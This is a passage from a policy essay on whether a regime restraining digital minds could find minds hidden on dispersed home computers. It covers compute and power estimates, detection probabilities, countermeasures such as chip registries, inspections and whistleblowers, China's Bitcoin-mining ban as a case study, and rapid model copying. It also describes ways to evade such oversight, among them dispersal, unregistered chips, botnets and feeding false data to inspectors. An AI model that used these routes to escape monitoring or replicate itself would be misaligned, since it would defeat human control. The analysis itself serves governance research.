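The last figure is an assumption here. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who surveyed the evidence in 2020, estimated that 10^15 operations a second is enough to replicate the brain's competence. Shiller uses that number for the whole human brain.

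If one mind needs 10^15 operations a second, Folding@home at its peak of 2.43 × 10^18 could have held about 2,400 minds, provided it ran nothing else. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted can together perform 1.57 × 10^22 operations a second, and one percent of that would hold about 157,000 minds.

The table repeats the calculation for larger and smaller minds. It includes 1.5 million gaming cards, all assumed to be high-end. That is a tenth of 15 million, the middle of the range in *Lattice*. The last row is for a hypothetical buyer who spent as much on AI chips as Bitcoin's equipment is worth.

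| Pool | Operations a second | Minds at 10^13 each | Minds at 10^15 each | Minds at 10^17 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, December 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 90,000 | 900 | 9 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 240,000 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 1% of AI chips, December 2025 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 16 million | 157,000 | 1,600 |
| 1.5 million high-end gaming cards | 5 × 10^20 | 50 million | 500,000 | 5,000 |
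| Bitcoin's $30 billion, spent on AI chips | 9 × 10^20 | 90 million | 900,000 | 9,000 |

These are upper limits, because all five rows assume that every operation goes to running minds. The gaming cards fall furthest short of their limit. At 10^13 operations a second per mind, one card could do the arithmetic for about 33 minds, but if each card has memory for only one, the population is 1.5 million instead of 50 million. At 10^17, a single mind would need about 300 cards working together, and delays between the cards would slow it further.

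The estimated number of minds changes by a factor of 10,000 from one side of the table to the other, depending on the computing assumed per mind. Any plausible error in the count of chips would change it far less. Even a regulator with perfect records of every computer in the world would not know whether a given pool could hold a population the size of a village or of a large country.

### Shiller's two methods

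Shiller estimated the total number of digital minds in two ways, without considering concealment. To estimate from demand, he lists possible uses for digital minds, such as virtual friends, tutors, office workers and game characters, then guesses when each product will become viable and how many people will adopt it. To estimate from supply, he projects the world's stock of AI chips, assumes that some fraction of it runs digital minds, and divides that fraction's computing power by the computing per mind, as in the formula above.

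| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high (97.5th percentile) | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

The high demand figures add up the upper estimates for each product, as though every product succeeded at once, so they are less likely than the label suggests. The moderate supply estimate assumes digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing, and the optimistic one assumes they get 0.1% of a larger stock of computing.

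Both supply estimates assume that each mind is very small. Shiller uses Llama-2 7B, a language model of 7 billion parameters published by Meta, and counts 100 tokens of its output as one second of a mind's life. That takes 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second, about 700 times less than Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. With Carlsmith's figure, the moderate estimate for 2030 falls from 44 million minds to about 62,000, and Shiller's scenarios for 2045 range from about 1,000 minds to 237 billion. Shiller calls his conclusions tentative, but he is more confident that computing is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds, since the supply seems sufficient for most of the uses he can foresee.

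The demand method doesn't carry over well to a hidden population, because a restraint regime would take most of those products off the market. Two of Shiller's more speculative categories fit better. Simulants are digital minds that live in simulated worlds for entertainment, art or research, and he notes that someone might create them for malevolent purposes as well as kind ones. Free agents would pursue their own goals without an assigned role. He expects few of these, but adds that without regulation some might reproduce, "which could lead to very large numbers", a possibility his model leaves out.

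Shiller assumes that both kinds would run continuously, whereas a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week. If users spread their conversations evenly across the week, 28 virtual friends could take turns on the hardware that one simulant needs. His totals count all 28, so the number running at any one time would be much smaller.

### The electricity bill

Spreading minds over many places does not reduce the electricity they need. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. Older equipment needs more power. A site full of 700-watt H100s would need about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, since Epoch AI finds that a whole site uses roughly twice the rated power of its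 chips.

At 10^15 operations a second per mind, one million minds would need at least 1.1 gigawatts continuously, about as much as 900,000 American households use. A single data centre could draw that much power, and so could a million homes hosting one mind each, with each home using nearly twice its usual power. At the average price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Shiller uses, each mind would cost about $1,900 a year to run, or $1.9 billion for the million. Dispersal would split this cost among the hosts and spread the load across many household meters instead of a single substation.

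| Computing per mind | Power for one million minds | Power per home, with one mind in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 operations a second | 11 megawatts | 11 watts |
| 10^15 operations a second | 1.1 gigawatts | 1.1 kilowatts |
| 10^17 operations a second | 110 gigawatts | 110 kilowatts |

The table uses the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres, which homes could not match. A home avoids most of the energy used for industrial cooling, but usually wastes more by running only one mind on each card. The 11 watts in the first row is especially unrealistic, because a working gaming card uses much more. A dispersed population would almost certainly use more power in total than the same population in a data centre.

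At the other end, 110 gigawatts is several times what all the world's AI chips need. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts their power needs at over 10 gigawatts, or perhaps 20 with site overheads. A billion minds at 10^15 each would need about 1,100 gigawatts, roughly a third of the world's electricity generation by Shiller's figure of 30,000 terawatt-hours a year.

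### Populations out of reach

At 10^15 operations a second per mind, volunteers have already pooled enough computing for a few thousand minds. Around 100,000 minds would take another effort the size of Folding@home, but with high-end cards and machines that ran nearly all day. A million would require about three million such cards, 15 to 30% of all those that *Lattice* counts, or a sum of money comparable to Bitcoin's. This is possible in principle, but every AI network so far has been at least a thousand times too small. A billion minds would need 50 times as many AI chips as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, so nobody could run that many, whether in one place or spread across many.

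If a mind needs only 10^13 operations a second, the number of cards with enough memory limits the population, and hundreds of thousands or low millions of minds look feasible today. If a mind needs 10^17, even a network like Folding@home made up of modern cards would hold fewer than a thousand minds.

Growth in chips will raise these numbers soon. Once the world's stock of AI chips reaches 100 million H100-equivalents, one percent of it would hold a million minds at Carlsmith's figure. That would happen in 2027 if sales continue at recent rates, or in early 2028 on the projection Satariano and colleagues reported. However, most new chips will go into large facilities, and the newest are the hardest to match with home hardware. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation provides half of the world's raw AI computing but about 73% of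 its capacity for running AI agents. For the work that long-lived minds would probably do, the share of computing capacity outside data centres is therefore smaller than the share of raw computing.

Retired chips could change that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips have a typical life of 3 to 6 years, so their owners will retire much of the 2025 stock by about 2031. Some will still work, and their owners may sell them cheaply. If a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 ended up in small sites, they could hold two million minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. This is speculative because the market for these used chips barely exists yet, although the chips themselves have already been made.

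Cutting the computing each mind needs to a tenth would multiply every population in the tables by ten, at least until memory becomes the limit. The stock of AI chips takes about two years to grow by the same factor at Emberson's rate. Better software would also work on computers that people already own, and a registry of chip sales would not record the improvement.

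## Whether many small sites are harder to find than one large one

Dividing a population among many sites makes each site less conspicuous but gives investigators more sites to find. Which effect matters more depends on how much a site's chance of discovery falls as the site shrinks, and on how much investigators can learn about the other sites from each one they find.

### The arithmetic of many sites

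Suppose a network has n sites and investigators have the same chance, p, of finding each of them within a given period. Suppose also that the finds are independent, so that finding one site makes it neither more nor less likely that they find another. Investigators then miss any one site with probability 1 − p and miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, which gives:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

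If investigators have a 0.1% chance of finding each of 1,000 small sites, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is 0.23%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 90%. Splitting a large site that investigators had a 90% chance of finding into 1,000 small ones therefore lowers the risk of any discovery only if each small site is more than about 390 times less likely to be found than the large one.

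The table gives the chance per site that produces the same 90% for networks of other sizes.

| Number of sites | Chance per site | Average number of finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.0023% | 2.3 |

Investigators who find a single large site have found the whole population. If the population is spread across 1,000 sites, they find 2.3 of them on average, and more than 99% of the population keeps running. The formula is therefore a good guide to whether a regime would detect a violation, but a poor one to whether it could stop it.

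The risk of discovery also accumulates over time. If each of 1,000 sites has a 0.01% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that at least one is found is about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. Over several decades, a population spread across that many sites probably couldn't escape notice completely.

### When one find leads to another

Real sites are rarely independent, because they share suppliers, software, installers and sources of money. In the extreme case, a thousand sites share one weakness, which investigators either notice or miss. If p is still 0.1%, the chance of any discovery is 0.1% instead of 63%, but one discovery would expose every site.

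Uncertainty about a detection method has a similar effect. Suppose a new method has a one-in-ten chance of working on small sites, and that investigators will find 1% of the sites if it does. The average chance per site is again 0.1%, but investigators have only a 10% chance of finding anything. Differences in how careful owners are have the opposite effect. If one of the thousand owners is careless and faces a 50% risk, while the other 999 face 0.05% each, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one find rises to 70%.

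Baker and colleagues expect a rational violator to choose the route with the least risk of detection. They add that small violations along several routes could be easier or harder to detect than one large violation, depending on how closely the risks of detection on each route are linked.

The damage from a first find depends on r, the average number of other sites each find leads to. If r is below 1, each direct find exposes about 1/(1 − r) sites in total, which is two sites when r is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If r is above 1, the trail can continue until investigators have found most of the network. In the thousand-site case with 2.3 direct finds, the network would lose about 23 sites at an r of 0.9 and could lose more than half at an r of 1.5.

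Rahman expects that inspectors who visit one site of a dispersed training run will find evidence that exposes the wider operation, which amounts to a high r. But he concedes that a regulator might be unable to prove that the site belonged to a network. Because newer training software keeps running when sites drop out, he advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time rather than one by one.

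For minds, r probably depends on whether the machines communicate. In the peer-to-peer networks that Kryś and colleagues describe, a new machine gets its instructions from its neighbours, so an investigator who seized one machine or joined the network could learn about others. A machine that runs one mind by itself might hold no trace of any other host. Investigators would then have to find other hosts through whoever supplied the model or recruited the owner.

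### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rates how well six measures would work against dispersed training if a regulator had put them in place, once for private ("non-state") evaders and once for governments. The ratings are his own judgements. The last column of the table is an inference about a different target, minds that run separately on home computers.

| Measure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Against separate minds at home |
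|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low, unless it covers gaming cards |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Depends on the hosts' loyalty |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low without good leads |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Very low |
| Traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Very low |

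Because a dispersed project needs extra chips, a regulator with a nearly complete registry is more likely to notice that some are missing. To check a chip's location, a trusted server would send it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and time the reply. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and several servers in known places can narrow the area further. It would also be a warning if many chips stopped replying at once.

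Rahman warns that an evader could supplement registered hardware with older, unregistered chips, which can't perform these checks.

The formula for sites also applies to whistleblowers. If each participant has a 0.5% chance of going to the authorities in a given year, a secret shared by 10 people has a 5% chance of getting out that year, and one shared by 500 has a 92% chance. Rahman therefore rates informants highly against private operations with hundreds of sites to install and maintain. He would copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. He rates informants low against states because one country's programme has difficulty reaching insiders in another.

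Some chips have much more memory for their speed than others, so a site can stay below a limit on operations per second and still hold a very large model. Rahman therefore proposes adding a memory threshold, which would require registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount on 16 H100s. In his simulations, this threshold forced an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and raised the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half.

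The limit wouldn't affect a gaming card with 32 gigabytes, but it would matter more for emulated brains. At one byte per connection, the low end of the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is 10^14 bytes. An emulation that size would need at least 78 unregistered sites working together.

Challenge inspections are visits at short notice to a suspected site. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, inspectors with a complete list of 1,000 sites would need more than 55 years to visit them all.

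In Rahman's simulations, cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from about $31 million to $2.8 billion, which is why bandwidth caps are rated highly. He doesn't recommend them, because caps that low would hurt every household, and someone who can afford a site full of AI chips can also pay for a faster connection. Traffic monitoring does badly because encryption hides what a site sends, and the volume may be no more than an ordinary household's. Neither measure would have much effect on digital minds that communicate in text.

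Rahman also thinks financial investigators would easily spot a private buyer spending $441 million on hardware for a model the size of Llama 3.1. But a thousand high-end gaming cards cost less than $2.5 million, and the hosts may already own them.

### What small sites do to Baker's six layers

Baker and colleagues limit their layers of checks to large projects. They count chips in many places as one large cluster only if a single entity controls them, so a population on independently owned machines would fall outside their scope. They briefly consider small-scale use of advanced models, and think most of the layers would fail there.

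Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work would have few insiders to draw on, because one person can run a finished model, whereas developing one can involve hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues add that automating AI work could reduce the number of insiders even in large projects. Sensors that measure power use could miss a small deployment if its consumption falls within their margin of error.

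Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about security features inside chips and devices that tap the data passing between chips, which might reveal even small-scale use. But an undeclared home computer would have no tap, and a mind that fits on one card sends no data between chips. They also suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which could work even if a project splits its computing into small clusters. However, they would consider exempting people with small numbers of chips, which could cover a home host with only one.

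### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

Bitcoin mining is a useful test of these judgements because a powerful government has tried to suppress it. Analysts track it by the hashrate, the number of guesses miners make at the puzzles each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses a second.

China banned mining in June 2021. According to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), the country's share of the world's hashrate was 43.98% that year. It had been higher in earlier years.

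The table shows what happened next. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The later ones come from two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, by Hashrate Index (2025) and Philpot (2026). Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, publishes both.

| Period | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate |
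|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | About 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

The miners revealed their presence through their connections to mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asks several pools for the countries where their members' internet addresses are registered. The pools in the sample accounted for between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate. This method shows that mining is happening in a country without locating any of the sites.

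Detection also took time. In October 2021 the newest figures, which ran to August, showed no mining in China. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there. The September figures, which showed more than a fifth of the world's mining back in China, did not come out until May 2022.

The reported figure of zero was probably wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity within a month. It thinks many never stopped, but hid their location at first and became less careful once the immediate danger had passed. The same data regularly placed about 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

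By January 2022 China's share of Bitcoin hashrate was about half its 2021 peak, and by June 2026 it was a little over a quarter of that peak. China's hashrate was nearly four times higher in June 2026 than in September 2021, but mining machines have become much faster, so the increase is weak evidence about the number of sites. Philpot attributes an 8% fall in the year to June 2026 to enforcement in Xinjiang. Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14% when Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) quoted the data company CryptoQuant's estimate of 15 to 20%.

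*Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) concludes that outright bans are very hard to enforce, even for a state with China's control over its economy. But mining may have survived as much because officials tolerated it as because miners hid it. The Cambridge researchers describe small, scattered operations in the first months after the ban, some with their own electricity supply. By 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025), companies as well as individuals were mining in provinces with cheap power and a boom in data-centre construction. Local officials could probably have found some of those companies if they had wanted to.

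On either reading, the chance of finding at least one site was close to 100%, and a large part of the industry was still operating five years after the ban. The case therefore supports the erosion view more than the tracking view, though a government that cared more about the ban might have enforced it better.

### Electricity meters as evidence

Hidden digital minds need electricity, so a utility's records are the most obvious place to look for them. Rahman's claim that sites below the proposed registration limits would be undetectable by electrical means seems too strong for homes. A site just under the 16-H100 limit would use as much power as about 13 households, which would stand out on a residential street but not in an industrial estate. One mind running at 10^15 operations a second would nearly double a home's usual demand, day and night. But a mind small enough to run on one gaming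 card might add only a few hundred watts, about as much as a dehumidifier.

Training also leaves a trace in electricity use. Ansari reports that training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as 120 households. Spreading that load across 1,200 homes would have raised each home's electricity use by about a tenth.

The main difficulty is false alarms. As with large sites, investigators can't tell from a steady power load what the computing is for, and Ansari notes that no published study gives the rate of false positives when they use power data to detect AI training. Classifiers that also used network and chip data identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but they were tested inside data centres whose owners cooperated.

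Suppose, optimistically, that a test based on home meters was right 95% of the time for both hosts and non-hosts. If 1,000 of a utility's million customers were hosting digital minds, the test would flag 950 of them and about 50,000 other customers, so inspectors would visit about 54 homes for every host they found. If they visited only homes that were also flagged by a second, equally accurate test, such as one based on purchases of graphics cards, about one in four would be a host, assuming the two tests' errors were independent.

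Detection also depends on whether anyone has a reason to look. A utility has little reason to investigate a customer who pays full price for steady consumption, but theft, subsidies and shortages give it or the government a motive. After power cuts in late 2021, Kazakhstan raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the country's hashrate fell only from 27 EH/s in October to 25 in January, partly because of the power cuts and an internet shutdown. Philpot put it at about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, after years of electricity rationing and action against illegal operators.

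Venezuela's government pursues miners who draw on the residential grid but apparently mines on a large scale itself. The country's estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the same quarter that the government reaffirmed its ban. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 EH/s in 2026, but Philpot attributes the fall to American and Israeli strikes that damaged the energy system, so it was not a success for detection.

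### How mining differs from running minds

Bitcoin's public ledger shows how quickly miners solve puzzles of known difficulty, so anyone can estimate the total hashrate. When Chinese miners switched off, the total fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, then recovered to 194 EH/s by late December. An analyst therefore knows roughly how much mining there is and only has to work out where it is. No ledger records how many digital minds are running, so a detection regime that found none could not tell how many, if any, it had missed.

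Mining pools have no obvious counterpart among digital minds either, because a mind on its own computer doesn't have to report to anybody. Most miners connect to a pool's servers, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance explains that they lose money if the connection is slow. This gives them a reason to use nearby servers, which limits how misleading the location data can be.

Bitcoin mining machines are also better evidence than gaming cards. They have only one use, so a police officer who finds a room full of them knows what the owner was doing. With gaming cards, somebody has to examine the software on the computer first.

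Profit makes mining harder to suppress, because it attracts new miners faster than a government can remove old ones. Hidden minds might earn nothing, so fewer people would host them. But profit also makes miners easy to discourage. Bitcoin's price fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, and Philpot reports that miners switched off older machines until the network was about 12% below its peak. A fine or a higher electricity tariff could have the same effect on miners, but much less effect on people who host minds out of conviction.

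### Willing, paid and unwitting hosts

Willing owners are probably the hardest to find, because they have no employer, may have bought nothing, and might each know only about their own machine. Recruitment is the weak point. If one applicant in a thousand works for the regulator, an organiser who accepts 1,000 applicants has a 63% chance of admitting at least one investigator. That investigator would receive a copy of the model and learn how the network recruits. An organiser who accepts only trusted friends avoids most of this risk but will struggle to reach a thousand hosts.

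Payments to hosts leave a trail, and hosts might earn more by informing on the organiser. Electricity for one mind running at 10^15 operations a second costs $1,900 a year, so a host would want at least that much. If the penalty were $1 million, the maximum under California's AI law SB 53, an informant who received 10 to 30% of it would collect $100,000 to $300,000. At $1,900 a year, the organiser would have to pay for decades to match that.

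Criminals already use malicious software to control networks of other people's computers, known as botnets. A hidden population could in principle run on one, but the owners wouldn't know they were hosts and so would have no loyalty to it. A mind would keep the graphics card busy, and owners might notice the noise, slower games or a higher electricity bill. An extra 400 watts around the clock costs about $700 a year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Finding one site could also expose thousands of others, because once security companies recognised the program, they could search for it on every computer they protect.

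Removing the population might be harder than finding it. Authorities can disable many botnets by seizing the servers that send them orders, but a mind that needs no orders would keep running until somebody cleaned each computer. Cleaning a computer would delete the mind despite Saad's legacy protections, but the owner never agreed to host it and would have a strong claim to have it removed.

### A trial with known sites

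A government could measure these probabilities by paying 1,000 households and small businesses to run an open model as a set of persistent agents for a year. A separate team, which did not know the addresses but had the powers of a restraint regime, would try to find the machines using meter readings, sales records, traffic data and inspections. The organisers would estimate the chance of finding each site and record how many innocent people the team investigated and how often one site led to another. They could run half of the agents separately and connect the other half, to see how much communication between agents helps the investigators. The trial could not test whether hosts would betray one another, because the participants would be doing nothing illegal.

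Police and utilities could provide evidence on loyalty by publishing records of their cases against illegal miners, including what drew their attention to each site, how long it had been running and whether it led them to other sites. These records would cover only the miners they caught, so researchers would need to compare them with an independent estimate of the total, such as one based on the hashrate.

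If each site in a network of 1,000 has a 0.023% chance of being found each year, there is a 90% chance that at least one will be found within ten years. A trial with 1,000 machines could not measure a chance that small, but it could show whether the true figure is far higher. It would be more informative to measure the average number of other sites that each find leads to. An average above 1 for unconnected machines would mean that investigators could dismantle a dispersed population from a few good leads, while an average near zero would mean that they had to find almost every host separately.

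## How much a restraint regime must catch, and what catching more would cost

People who favour restraint have different aims, and facility monitoring serves some of those aims much better than others. A regime that finds two hosts in a thousand has failed if it was meant to prevent any digital mind from existing, but it may have done well enough at keeping the total small, since the hosts it missed might hold only a thousand minds between them.

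### Three targets

A regime could aim to prevent all digital minds. It could set a ceiling, such as a million minds. Or it could aim for people to create fewer minds, and mistreat fewer, than they would without the regime. Saad allows for this last aim in a footnote to *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, where he notes that prevention can also mean lowering the expected number of digital minds.

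Suppose people would create ten million digital minds if nothing stopped them, and a regime prevents 99% of these, leaving 100,000. That would almost fully meet a goal of reducing the number, and it would be well below a ceiling of one million, but it would not meet a goal of zero.

The moral case for reducing the number of digital minds is that mistreatment would probably grow with that number, as Mogensen and colleagues argue in *Digital Minds*. On that reasoning, preventing even one mind is a gain, however many others remain.

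A ceiling is harder to keep than the example suggests, because computing grows. At the rate Emberson measured, the world's stock of AI chips increases tenfold in about two years. If a regime always misses the same share of all computing, 1,000 hidden minds become a million in six years. To hold the number steady, the regime would have to cut the share it misses tenfold every two years. Home equipment probably improves more slowly than data centres do, so the hidden number might grow more slowly too, but perhaps still too fast for a restraint meant to last fifty years.

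### Prevention by degrees

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that prevention doesn't require a ban. He is responding to an argument he often hears, that prevention is out of reach because it requires a ban and a ban is out of reach. Vaccines are worth having even when they don't eradicate a disease, and a government could likewise ban only certain kinds of digital mind, or ban them only in its own territory or for a few years. Where a government can't prevent everything, he thinks it should start with the minds most likely to matter morally and those open to the worst mistreatment.

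Most of Saad's alternatives to a ban depend on markers, features that make a system more likely to matter morally for its own sake, such as having a body, continuing to learn after training, and certain kinds of internal feedback. Developers could prefer designs with fewer markers when other things are equal, and researchers could look for training methods that keep markers from appearing. As far as he knows, nobody spends anything on this research, and he would be delighted if the leading companies gave it 0.01% of their research budgets.

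Governments could tax models according to their markers and scale of use, subsidise models without markers, or make developers liable for mistreatment and require them to carry insurance. They could also require an evaluation before release. A model with few markers would pass at once, while one above a set probability of mattering morally would face further tests or need a licence, which might require the developer to preserve the model's weights and interview it about its welfare. Saad admits that no government is likely to adopt these measures soon, but thinks they stand a better chance than a ban if the subject becomes mainstream.

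Almost all of these measures work on developers, and few reach a privately owned machine. A tax or a reporting duty applies only to uses the authorities can see. A licence can stop a company from publishing a model, but does not affect copies people already have. Liability would affect a private owner only after someone had discovered the mistreatment. Design choices reach furthest, because every copy of a published model inherits them. If a developer leaves out continual learning, a home copy lacks it too until its owner finds a way to add it.

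Ansari's ratings of controls on models in use lead to a similar conclusion. Fifteen of his twenty mechanisms are based on technology that large providers already use commercially, but he considers them ready only when the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Someone who runs a model at home is both provider and user, and can also retrain the model.

Saad also warns that penalties for markers give developers a reason to hide them, or to remove whatever evaluators look for while keeping the feature that matters. These weaknesses would do limited damage to a regime designed to achieve a reduction, since most digital minds would probably run in companies' data centres.

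### Cruelty in private

*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to care about the machines that such measures miss. It assumes that AI will bring explosive economic growth, that private citizens will own far more computing power, and that software capable of suffering will become available, perhaps including uploaded people or animals. It predicts that some owners will then torture the minds on their computers. People already write online that they enjoy putting AI characters through gory or distressing scenes, though the essay takes no position on whether doing this to current AI is wrong.

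One reply is that anyone can already torture an animal in secret, and no society inspects every barn to prevent it. But according to the essay, the owner of a digital mind could engineer it to suffer far more intensely than any animal can, and probably for longer.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a faster machine would cause more suffering in a day. This claim about duration is weak for present home machines. Shiller counts 100 tokens of output as one second of a mind's life. By that measure, a gaming card that produces 50 tokens a second would give a mind only about six months of experience in a year. Smaller models run faster, but are probably less likely to be minds.

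The case for caring about very small numbers depends on the claim about intensity, which can't be tested because nobody knows how to measure suffering in a machine. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million minds in the earlier example would belong to cruel owners, and the regime stops only half of those because it deters careful people more easily than cruel ones. It still prevents about 99% of all the minds. If each victim of cruelty suffers ten times as much as an ordinary mistreated mind, the regime prevents more than 98% of the suffering. If each suffers 10,000 times as much, it prevents only a little over half.

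Someone who believes the higher figure has a strong reason to want zero, at least for the minds that are easiest to torment. A regime could get partway there by following Saad's advice to put the most vulnerable kinds first, being strict about those and lenient about the rest.

Bostrom and Shulman compare the problem to child abuse and suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services. Those services depend heavily on teachers, doctors and neighbours who see the child. Nobody sees a mind on a private computer unless the owner allows it, and the owner controls whether the mind can call for help. But some cruel owners would presumably talk about what they do, as people do now, and investigators could follow those leads without searching every home.

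### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad has also helped to devise a strategy against suffering in the minds that people do create. It is called Access, Monitor, Prevent, and access here means being able to know what a system experiences. A thought experiment is supposed to provide it:

1. Engineers replace a healthy person's neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job, until the whole brain is digital.
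2. Suppose that the digital brain's experiences were very different from the person's. Then some replacement along the way, covering no more than a tenth of the brain, must have made a large difference, for instance by turning an experience of red into one of green.
3. The engineers could swap that part back and forth. The person's colours would flip each time, but he or she would go on insisting that nothing had changed, because the brain would work exactly as before.
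4. A rational person could hardly be so wrong about his or her own experience, so the digital brain's experiences are probably similar to the original ones.

Under the strategy, a developer may create an advanced system only if a chain of replacements like this could in principle connect it to a normal human. The developer then monitors the system for the internal states that accompany suffering in humans and prevents it from entering them. Brain emulations would probably qualify, but today's machine-learning models almost certainly would not, because their organisation differs too much from a brain's.

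Monitoring and prevention work only if the operator can read the system's internal states and wants to spare it pain. A cruel owner could use the same readings to make the pain worse, and a regulator who doesn't know about the machine has no readings.

The strategy also permits the minds that are hardest to hide. Emulating a brain at human speed takes about 1,000 H100s by the lower of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, so the permitted minds would mostly live at sites that a regulator could find and inspect. The trained models it forbids can fit on a gaming card. The strategy could therefore work well as a licence condition for large facilities, but it would not help find small ones.

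### Whether a small hidden group could multiply

Some people might worry that a small group of well-treated minds could expand suddenly when more computing became available. Bostrom and Shulman emphasise that AI reproduction is rapid and cheap.

Copying would take little time. A 40-billion-parameter model compressed to 22 gigabytes takes about 51 minutes to send over an average American household's upload link. If every home with a copy kept sending it to new homes, one at a time, one copy would become a billion after 30 doublings, in a little over a day. Suitable machines would run out long before then.

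By the same arithmetic, the size of the original group hardly matters. Growing from one mind to 1,000 takes ten doublings, so cutting a hidden group from 1,000 minds to one would delay its expansion by only about eight and a half hours. Removing the last mind would gain nothing if somebody kept the model file. A regime worried about sudden growth would do better to control stored models and unmonitored hardware than to hunt for small groups.

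This conclusion has exceptions. A hidden group might hold the only copies of a stolen or secret model. Its members might have learned information that no published model contains, or be capable agents that could acquire computing for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, to remove the political incentive for making them. That would not remove the motive of someone who simply wants more minds to exist.

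### Inspecting private computers

A regime meant to catch every hidden digital mind would eventually have to look inside people's homes. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, tentatively proposing that society needs the power to monitor any computer that could host a digital mind, including privately owned ones. Their purpose is to protect digital minds, which they hope will one day thrive, but a regime to prevent them would need the same powers.

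One proposal for protecting privacy is to use a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked.

A restraint regime would have trouble using this idea. It could hardly enforce a rule against digital minds by sending out millions of them, so the inspector would have to be a simpler program. That program would need a definition of what to look for, and researchers have no agreed test. It could probably recognise a large model in memory, but many people will have lawful models on their computers. If it wrongly reported one computer in 10,000, the owners of 15 million gaming cards would face about 1,500 false accusations a year. If minds became small enough to run on the four to five billion ordinary processors that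 *Lattice* counts, there would be 400,000 to 500,000 a year. An owner who controlled the machine might also feed the inspector false information, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument for surveillance on this scale. It holds that at some level of technological development, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left its present condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes and can't solve the worst problems of global coordination. The classic example is a biological weapon that one person could make at home. A stable world would then need extremely effective preventive policing as well as stronger global governance.

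As an illustration, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI checking the recordings for signs of a crime. He estimates that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1% of the world's yearly output, according to a press account reproduced in the mailing-list post *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*. At that price, tags for eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion.

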